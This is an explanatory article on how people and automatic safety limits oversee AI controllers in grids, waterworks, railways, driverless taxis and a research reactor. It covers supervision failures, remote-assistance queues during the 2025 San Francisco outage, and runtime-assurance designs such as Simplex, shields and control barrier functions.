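| Taking over after failure | An operator runs the pumps by hand when the AI controller crashes | Processes that stay safe while a person catches up, which can take half an hour |

The usual terms for human supervision are "human in the loop" for approval, "human on the loop" for watching, and "human in command" for setting limits. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend approval for restoring service after an outage, watching for steady operation, and command for crises. They leave balancing a grid within milliseconds to machines. They treat taking over as part of watching, but watching requires attention while taking over requires practised skill, and a person can have one without the other.

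Operators at Fadhili and Drayton Valley set limits for the AI controller and monitor it. Having operators approve the controller's actions suits a trial period, such as the six months of operator review at ENEOS.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a simple test of whether a person can act soon enough. Every action has a last time to decide:

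last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a generator needs 12 minutes to relieve it, the operator has 8 minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and decide what to do. For the Spanish gas plant that needed an hour and a half to start, the operator had to decide by about 11 o'clock, an hour before the first oscillation.

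### Noticing a problem that hardly ever happens

A human safeguard works only if the person notices the problem, understands it, acts in time, and does better than the machine would have done alone. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the person prevents about 66% of the accidents (0.9⁴).

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits, cast doubt on each of these steps. Its best-known irony is that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate.

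Operators have trouble noticing problems because so little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working.

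A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a leak in the reservoir grows by 10 litres a second every hour, and the pumps have 100 litres a second to spare. The AI controller raises the pumping rate each hour and holds the level at 4 metres. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong for ten hours. When the level starts to fall, the pumps have no capacity left. A display of the pumping rate next to the level would have shown the trend throughout.

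### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The utility there, FirstEnergy, used a program that gave its operators visual and audible alerts about events on the grid, according to IT World Canada. The program stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and the operators did not know. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. The operators "took no action" that might have contained the trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

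According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), nobody in FirstEnergy's control room realised for more than an hour that the computer system was not working properly. The company's computer staff knew about the problem and were trying to fix it.

At least one operator in the control room had been worried about low voltage since 1:13 and had asked for more reactive power, according to the Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the inquiry found FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. But operators were unlikely to disconnect a city's customers without knowing that the lines were down.

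NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, and explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The Task Force likewise found that FirstEnergy did not use an effective contingency analysis, a calculation of what would happen if the grid lost another line. Such a calculation might have revealed the danger without any alarm.

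A silent alarm panel looked the same to the operators whether the grid was healthy or the alarm program had failed. One inexpensive fix is to have the program send a test signal every minute, and a separate device sound a horn in the control room if the signal stops. Bainbridge had suggested "alarms on alarms" twenty years before the failure at FirstEnergy. The horn has to be where the operators can hear it, because the people at FirstEnergy who knew about the failure were not the ones running the grid.

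### Understanding the problem, and trusting the machine too much

Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only supervises an AI controller may lack that feel when trouble starts, and so have to make urgent decisions with very little information.

An AI controller's output can mislead its supervisor through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. But five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the others gave experts a realistic version of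 their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts and suitable tasks.

This is fairly good news for control rooms, since their operators are experts with a lot at stake. A long run of correct advice might still make them check less carefully. Bainbridge thought people would not monitor a machine effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. If an operator approves a pumping rate every half hour and the AI controller is wrong once in a thousand proposals, a bad proposal arrives about every three weeks, after hundreds of good ones. A short experiment is unlikely to reproduce such a long run.

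Research with the people who run grids, railways and airspace should be a better guide, but so far it has produced more tools and test plans than results. The largest effort is AI4REALNET, a European project whose partners include grid companies, railways and Portugal's air-traffic service. It covers three arrangements: full human control with AI support, joint control in which people and AI learn from each other, and full control by AI. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report on the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Its results are for algorithms, and none come from trials with operators.

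GridOptions, an AI tool already in a control room, helps operators relieve overloaded power lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes it as the first AI decision-support tool at a transmission operator. It offers several plans, with evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject, and the operator keeps full control. The researchers expect this to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust. That seems plausible, because an operator who has to compare plans can't simply click "accept". A proper test would have to include cases where every plan offered is bad.

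### Acting in time, with skills that fade

Bainbridge divided failures by speed. If operators have several minutes to respond, they can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If the process fails within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

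The equipment around the operator also adds delay. On German railways, dispatchers usually have to telephone each change of plan to the staff who set the signals. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes a system that suggests solutions to conflicts between trains in real time. Ideally, it would also send the chosen solution to the signal staff digitally. When a dispatcher has a dozen changes to make, avoiding phone calls might save more time than getting suggestions faster.

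An operator who acts in time must still do better than the machine would have, and that depends on practice. Bainbridge reports that experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target, much as the reservoir did with a 20-minute delay. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an AI controller may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

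Supervisors also have trouble judging whether to intervene. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

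To compare human controllers with AI, researchers need to give both the same test. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe one they built with NATS, the British air-traffic company. They adapted the basic course for trainee controllers, which follows the regulator's requirements. The AI agent handles three half-hour simulated exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and a certified assessor decides whether it passes.

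The researchers also checked whether instructors agree with one another. They mixed recordings of trainees and agents, and at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour scenarios. Grading of this kind is a much better measure than a score the developers invented. However, the course is only the first stage of a controller's training, and the test leaves out radio communication. The two agents in the trial follow expert rules or an optimisation method rather than a learned policy. They also work alone, so the test can show whether a machine controls traffic well but not whether a supervisor would catch its mistakes.

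### When every system asks for help at once

Suppose a company runs 200 pumping stations with AI controllers, and a controller that has low confidence in its plan waits for a remote operator to confirm it. Each station sends a request about once every 100 minutes, so two requests arrive a minute. Ten operators spend two minutes on each request, so they can handle five a minute. By the standard formula for random arrivals (Erlang C), fewer than 1% of requests have to wait. If requests doubled to four a minute, the average wait would still be only 25 seconds.

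Then a storm hits the whole region, and all 200 controllers ask for help within ten minutes. The operators clear 50 requests in that time and leave 150 waiting. The last one waits 30 minutes more. If requests arrive steadily, one that arrives t minutes into the surge waits

wait = t × (arrivals per minute / requests cleared per minute − 1)

With 20 requests arriving each minute, a request made at minute 5 waits 15 minutes and one made at minute 10 waits 30. The operators are working as well as before, but the company chose their number assuming that stations would send requests at unrelated times, and the storm caused them all to send requests at around the same time.

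On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

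Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which some reports misstated as 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

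Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 to those abroad, so the communication link was not the bottleneck. It also says that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If each request took two minutes, as in the pumping example, 70 assistants would clear 35 a minute. A single request from each of the 829 cars at once would keep them all busy for about 24 minutes, with nobody left for other cities. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo's account of the evening gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times. Such figures are scarce across the industry. When a US senator asked seven companies about their remote assistants, none disclosed how often the assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*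 (2026).

A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

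The stalled cars also got in one another's way. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. In that case, the queue takes even longer to clear than the formula predicts.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, though the rule that made cars ask a human when in doubt was part of their design. The rule is safe for one car, but it blocked streets when hundreds of cars were in doubt at once. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

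### Fewer requests, through limits set in advance

The simplest remedy is for the system to ask operators for help less often. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send instructions to the whole fleet. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the pumping example, if one instruction settled three-quarters of the cases, the operators would receive 50 requests in ten minutes, the most they can handle.

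This works only for conditions that somebody has foreseen. Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again on the Fourth of July, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m., before the cars could get stuck (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

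That early pause was a sensible limit, set in advance, but it came after the first flood. The floods were a different problem from the dark signals, so they don't show whether the fix for those signals works. A waterworks also can't suspend service when it rains, as a taxi company can.

### Displays that show uncertainty

A display can show the supervisor how far to trust the AI controller. For the reservoir, it might give a predicted level of 3.4 metres with a range from 2.9 to 3.9, instead of 3.4 alone. The supervisor would then know that the water could fall below the firefighting reserve.

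AI4REALNET is developing such estimates, partly with conformal prediction. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that grid tools still need better measures of uncertainty and reliability before operators can trust them appropriately. So far, the argument for these displays is based mainly on reasoning about what operators need. The range also depends on accurate data, so it would not have exposed the loose sensors at Taum Sauk.

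Bainbridge warns that operators who depend on computer displays are in trouble if the displays disappear in an emergency. She cites a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use software for the detail. She also recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously". Operators can easily overlook a wide range on a screen, so the AI controller should sound an alarm when the range crosses a safety limit.

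### Staffing for the worst hour

The pumping company would need 40 operators instead of ten to keep pace with 200 requests in ten minutes. With 27, the longest wait would be about five minutes. Most of these operators would have nothing to do on a normal day, which would be expensive and would recreate the problem of people watching screens where nothing happens.

Keeping reserve operators on call is a compromise. If 30 extra operators join ten minutes after a surge begins, 150 requests are already waiting, but the larger team clears them in seven and a half minutes instead of 30 minutes. The company still has to detect the surge quickly. Waymo says it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

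At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED also reports that, from July 2026, a California law requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Regulating response time is a good approach because it lets each company work out how many people it needs. However, the rule covers only the hotline, so the cars' own requests can still pile up unseen.

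### Drills with the AI switched off

Operators need regular practice because manual control skills fade without use. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how the process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. At the reservoir, an operator could run the pumps manually for an hour in calm weather, with the float switch still active. This would give up a little of the AI controller's savings but show whether operators could still do it.

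The evidence that drills help operators take over from an AI controller is indirect. Older studies of process operators support the claim that manual skill fades, but none of the trials described here measures whether drills improve takeovers. Drills also can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore advised training people in general problem-solving strategies, and considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to the profession's standard remedies, including training and procedures, which can enlarge the problems they are meant to solve. An operator who has rehearsed one emergency many times may mistake a different emergency for it.

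Organisations need practice, just as individuals do. Koopman called on Waymo to hold mock disasters and invite city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, along with tabletop and on-road exercises to test them.

A real emergency had exposed the telephone hotline's weakness before the power cut. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had to call the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. An exercise that included the hotline would probably also have exposed the weakness before the power cut.

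## Safety limits and fallback controllers outside the AI

A supervisor who needs several minutes to respond cannot stop a mistake that does damage in seconds, so engineers also put automatic limits around an AI controller. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the plant, though nobody can fully verify it. A much simpler device, which engineers can verify, corrects it or takes over before the controller breaks a limit. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting control systems from malware, describes the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in pacemakers and avionics. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

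The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the method.

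Runtime assurance is attractive for AI mainly because the safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works. A water company could retrain its policy every week without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

The most basic safety limit is a fixed range for each set point, like the ones at Drayton Valley. But it does not account for the plant's current state, and a pumping rate that is harmless when a reservoir is half empty can make it overflow when it is nearly full. Three more advanced designs also use that state.

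### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an AI controller, a fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The fallback controller is simpler and usually less efficient than the AI controller. Engineers certify the fallback controller and the decision module in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

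The decision module can't simply wait until the plant reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback controller, starting from there, can keep the plant within its limits from then on. The switching rule uses these states:

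1. Read the plant's state and the command the AI proposes.
2. Calculate the state that this command would lead to.
3. If that state is recoverable, send the AI's command.
4. If it is not, send the fallback controller's command.

A plant that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the AI's command passes only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the fallback controller's command leads to one by definition.

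The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. If control returns too soon, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the fallback controller stops a reservoir's pumps half a metre below the limit. The level drops by a centimetre, the AI gets control back and restarts the pumps, and the fallback stops them again. This repeated switching wears out the pumps. One solution is to set a separate condition for returning control, such as the level falling to one metre below the limit or an operator giving approval.

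### A shield that simulates each action

Working out every recoverable state in advance can be impractical for a large system, so a shield checks only the current case, by simulation. Hobbs and colleagues' version simulates one step of the AI's command, followed by a period under the fallback controller. It allows the command only if the plant stays within its limits throughout the simulation and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely.

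Suppose a reservoir rises by 5 centimetres a minute with both pumps running, as Taum Sauk's did. The AI chooses a pumping rate every five minutes. The fallback is to stop the pumps, which slow down evenly over four minutes and raise the water another 10 centimetres in that time. The water is 55 centimetres below the limit when the AI commands five more minutes of full pumping. In the simulation, the water rises 25 centimetres during those five minutes and 10 more while the pumps slow down. It ends 20 centimetres below the limit, so the shield allows the command.

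Five minutes later the water is 30 centimetres below the limit, and the AI sends the same command. This time the simulation ends 5 centimetres above the limit. The shield blocks the command and stops the pumps, and the water peaks 20 centimetres below the limit. A shield that simulated only the next five minutes would have predicted a level 5 centimetres below the limit and allowed the command. The reservoir would then have overflowed even if the shield had stopped the pumps at its next decision.

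With this kind of check, even the fallback controller doesn't have to be proved safe beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let it be a neural network or an MPC program. If its latest plan fails the check, the system keeps following the last plan that passed, as the plan-checking module described earlier does. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this arrangement is safe and demonstrate it on groups of robots and of F-16 aircraft, with controllers that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

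The longer the simulated period, however, the more sensitive the prediction is to noise and errors in the model.

### The control barrier function

Both of these designs switch abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function restricts the AI gradually as the plant approaches a limit. Let h be the distance between the water and the limit, so that h is positive when the reservoir is safe. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

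dh/dt ≥ −α h

The constant α sets how quickly the plant may use up the remaining distance. In the reservoir, h shrinks as fast as the water rises, so the level may rise no faster than α × h. The table uses an α of 0.1 per minute.

| Distance below the limit | Fastest rise allowed |
|---|---|
| 100 cm | 10 cm a minute, more than the pumps can deliver |
| 50 cm | 5 cm a minute, or full pumping |
| 20 cm | 2 cm a minute |
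| 5 cm | 0.5 cm a minute |

Suppose the AI keeps asking for full pumping, so that the level always rises as fast as the filter allows. The distance is then

h(t) = h(0) e^(−αt)

This keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If it starts at 50 centimetres, 18 centimetres are left after ten minutes and 2.5 after half an hour.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general theory. The filter picks the command u that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the AI's own command, u_AI, by minimising (u − u_AI)². An AI command that already satisfies the inequality passes unchanged. The paper's central theorem is that a controller keeps the system in the safe set if its commands satisfy the inequality and change continuously. If noise pushes the system out, the same inequality drives it back.

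The theorem requires that some available command always satisfies the inequality, and choosing h so that this is true can be difficult. For a car approaching a wall, the distance d alone does not work, because the brakes change the car's speed v and affect the distance only later. A better choice is

h = 2 a d − v²

where a is the strongest braking available. At 30 metres per second and with braking of 6 metres per second squared, h reaches zero 75 metres from the wall, which is the distance the car needs to stop.

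The theorem also assumes that the model is correct. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a system subject to disturbances stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. If the model omits a stream that raises the reservoir by half a centimetre a minute, the water can settle 5 centimetres above the limit, because the filter doesn't order a release large enough to balance the stream until the water reaches that level.

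A plant with a safety filter can also stay within its safety limits but fail to operate as intended. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how adding such a filter to a stable controller can make the system settle in the wrong state, cycle endlessly or drift without limit.

### How much margin to leave

All three designs need room for delay and measurement error. Suppose the reservoir rises by at most 0.05 metres a minute, 6 minutes pass between a change in the level and the end of pumping, and the sensor may read up to 0.2 metres too low. The controller must stop filling when the displayed level is still below the limit by

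margin = 0.05 × 6 + 0.2 = 0.5 metres

The first term covers the rise during the delay, and the second covers water already present but missing from the reading. The table shows the highest level the water can reach if the designer keeps the 0.5-metre margin but one or both figures are wrong.

| True delay | True sensor error | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.2 m | Exactly at the limit |
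| 10 minutes | 0.2 m | 0.2 m above |
| 6 minutes | 0.5 m | 0.3 m above |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 m | 0.5 m above |
| 3 minutes | 0.1 m | 0.25 m below |

Taum Sauk's margin of 91 centimetres was larger than this, but the display there read more than a metre too low.

The error and delay figures must be worst cases. If 0.2 metres is only the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the sensor reads more than 0.2 metres low about 16% of the time. The delay must also include the wait until the filter's next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common rule for this part of the margin, based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

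A barrier function needs a smaller α if its readings are old. With a 6-minute delay, the filter behaves like the delayed loop analysed earlier, with α in place of K, and the level can overshoot the limit if α × 6 exceeds 1/e. An α of 0.1 would let the water rise about 6 centimetres above the limit. An α of 0.06 prevents the overshoot, but the filter then starts slowing the pumps 83 centimetres below the limit instead of 50. Any allowance for sensor error would increase that distance.

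A margin can also be too wide. If half a metre of a reservoir goes unused, the owner has less energy to sell, and operators may switch off a filter that keeps interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They judged from test flights that pilots would accept a recovery that started less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late.

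Better measurements allow a smaller margin. Halving the sensor error to 0.1 metres would reduce the margin from 0.5 to 0.4 metres. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same for filters that work with an uncertain state, which can be less cautious when the estimates are better.

### Malik's test on simulated grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety shield on simulated power grids in Grid2Op. The reinforcement learning policies learned on a small 14-node grid and, according to the paper's appendix, could either disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would carry more than 98% of its limit.

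Malik tested a single policy and a two-layer policy, whose upper layer chooses a goal for the network's layout, each with and without the shield. An episode ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 steps. Over 30 episodes in normal conditions, the shield raised the single policy's average survival from 164 steps to 188 and lowered its average peak line loading from 92% to 89% of the limit.

The other two main tests were harder. In one, a line was out of service on the small grid, and in the other, the policies controlled a larger grid without retraining.

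| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line out, small grid | Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two layers with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Single policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two layers | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two layers with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

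With a line out, the shield tripled the single policy's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the limit that the paper calls a hard invariant. The likely reason is that the shield can only veto an action and fall back on doing nothing, which can leave another line overloaded after the outage.

The two-layer controller did much better, but the shield intervened only once in four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Line-outage results for the two-layer policy without the shield would have settled this, but Malik does not report any.

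On the larger grid, every controller lasted the full 200 steps, so they cannot be ranked by survival. The shield lowered the two-layer policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. But the single policy without a shield reached only 0.88, which does not support the paper's general claim that such policies are brittle.

The line-outage results are averages over 20 episodes, while others are averages over five, the paper's default. A controller that collapses in one episode out of ten on average would still have a 12% chance of getting through 20 episodes without a collapse, and a 59% chance of getting through five. The difference between 50 and 158 steps is too large to dismiss as luck, but a difference of 0.01 in loading means very little.

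The experiment also tested the shield's logic under unusually easy conditions, with nearly perfect information. The shield received the complete state of the grid and predicted the next step with the same simulator that ran the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast approximate model, and that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop slowly.

The paper also describes its larger grid inconsistently, giving it 118 nodes in one place and 59 lines in another, although connecting 118 nodes takes at least 117 lines. It still contains an instruction to replace two placeholder figures. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a shield can help a weak policy survive longer in simulation, but it provides little evidence about how often a shielded controller would fail on a real grid.

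### What every filter assumes

A safety filter is any module that blocks or changes unsafe commands. It depends on four assumptions, and each of the three failure modes can violate at least one of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail at a reservoir | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate is true | The sensors read a metre too low | Misreading |
| The model is true | The pumps take ten minutes to stop, but the model allows four | Misreading |
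| There is time to check and act | The stop command arrives after the water has reached the limit | Delay |
| A safe action is available | The water is low, but the plan forbids pumping | Layer conflict |

A filter that reads the same faulty gauge as the AI will make the same mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes this point about filters that share a planner's corrupted camera images or maps. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a single failure of sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both the check and the fallback. The filter should therefore have at least one instrument that the AI does not use.

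A safety filter that misreads the situation can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If an F-16's navigation system fails, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added checks that disable the recovery when a supporting system has failed. This prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot without Auto GCAS protection until the fault clears.

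Accurate models can be too slow for real-time control. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Purdue University's research reactor, where a computer model has to keep up with a one-second control cycle. Detailed simulations took about 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and flow. The team trained a neural network that predicts the neutron flux in well under a second. Its average error against measurements at the edge of the core was about 18%, compared with about 7% for the detailed simulation. A filter that used the faster model would need a wider margin.

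Layer conflict is harder to prevent, because a filter usually protects one limit over a short period. In the earlier example of the evening pumping ban, a filter that looked half an hour ahead would have approved every command until the water was nearly at the 3-metre limit. Its fallback would then have started the pumps, which the plan prohibited. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in driving, where most filters check for collisions and road edges but not whether a higher-level command leaves the car able to complete its route.

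Two filters can also conflict. For example, where a treatment works pumps clean water up to a hilltop reservoir, one filter might stop the pumps when the reservoir is full, and another might start them when the tank at the works is about to overflow. If the reservoir and the tank are both full, no pumping command satisfies both filters. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. One design deals with the most critical danger first and accepts that the aircraft may cross the boundary. A single integrated filter could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which is about telecom networks, likewise warns that checking individual decisions is not enough when there are several independent controllers.

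A filter also needs its own copy of the limits, in case an agent rewrites them.

### When switching off is not safe

The simplest fallback is to stop. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a harmless state when something breaks, and fail-operational if it has to keep working, perhaps less efficiently.

A distillation column, like the one an AI controller ran for ENEOS, can usually be fail-safe. The fallback cuts the heat and the feed, boiling stops, and the liquid drains to the bottom. The company loses some product and spends hours restarting. Not all chemical equipment can be made fail-safe this way. At Moerdijk, closing a line to protect the flare trapped gas in a reactor that was still heating up.

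A grid has no safe resting state, because its customers, including hospitals and water pumps, need power every second. Disconnecting a power station protects its equipment, but the other stations must then supply more power. In the Spanish blackout of April 2025, each disconnection helped trigger the next.

A waterworks can safely stop its pumps when a tank is nearly full, but only for a while. If the town draws 325 cubic metres an hour, as in the earlier evening example, water 4 metres deep in the tank falls to the firefighting reserve in about three hours.

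Vehicles differ in the same way. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a car can stop and a helicopter-like drone can land, so a fallback can bring either to rest. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft's may be to enter a safe orbit.

A grid can keep running when its AI controller is switched off, with the governors and voltage regulators still working and a conventional program or an operator taking over the set points. Holding the AI's last set points is a reasonable fallback for a few minutes. But if demand rises by 20 megawatts a minute while the set points are held, the reserves have to cover an extra 600 megawatts after half an hour. The conventional program therefore has to be ready to run with current data.

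The fallback controller must also be able to manage the grid in the condition the AI leaves it. Suppose an AI controller runs lines at 98% of their limits because it can reroute power within seconds, while the older fallback controller needs 10% spare capacity to work safely. The fallback controller could not take over without overloading a line. The AI would have to keep lines below 90%, which gives up some of the savings that justified installing it. This loss is unavoidable in a Simplex design, because the AI may only put the grid in states from which the fallback controller can recover.

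### An AI loop on a working reactor

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning (RL) model adjusted the power of a real nuclear reactor. The laboratory ran the experiment with Purdue University and the University of Illinois, using a control loop that linked high-performance computers in Idaho, the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The researchers first used a conventional digital control loop and then added the RL model, which ran inside a simulation of the reactor's physics. The model made small corrections to keep the power steady, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

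The reactor's own safety system stayed in place and could override the AI throughout. The AI also had very little physical control over the reactor. Theos and colleagues explain that data leaves PUR-1's control system through a one-way link, so no commands can return through it. The AI's commands go instead to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and moves an auxiliary rod. The AI cannot move the main control rods, and the auxiliary rod, which contains indium foil, changes the reactor's power only slightly.

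This arrangement depends less on the four assumptions than a software filter does. If the AI misread the reactor or its command arrived late, the auxiliary rod could do only limited harm. Both problems were realistic. In separate tests, sending encrypted data from the reactor took about 390 milliseconds on average, which left 610 milliseconds of the one-second cycle for everything else. The ultrasonic sensor that measured the rod's position was noisy and picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the team moved it and averaged its readings.

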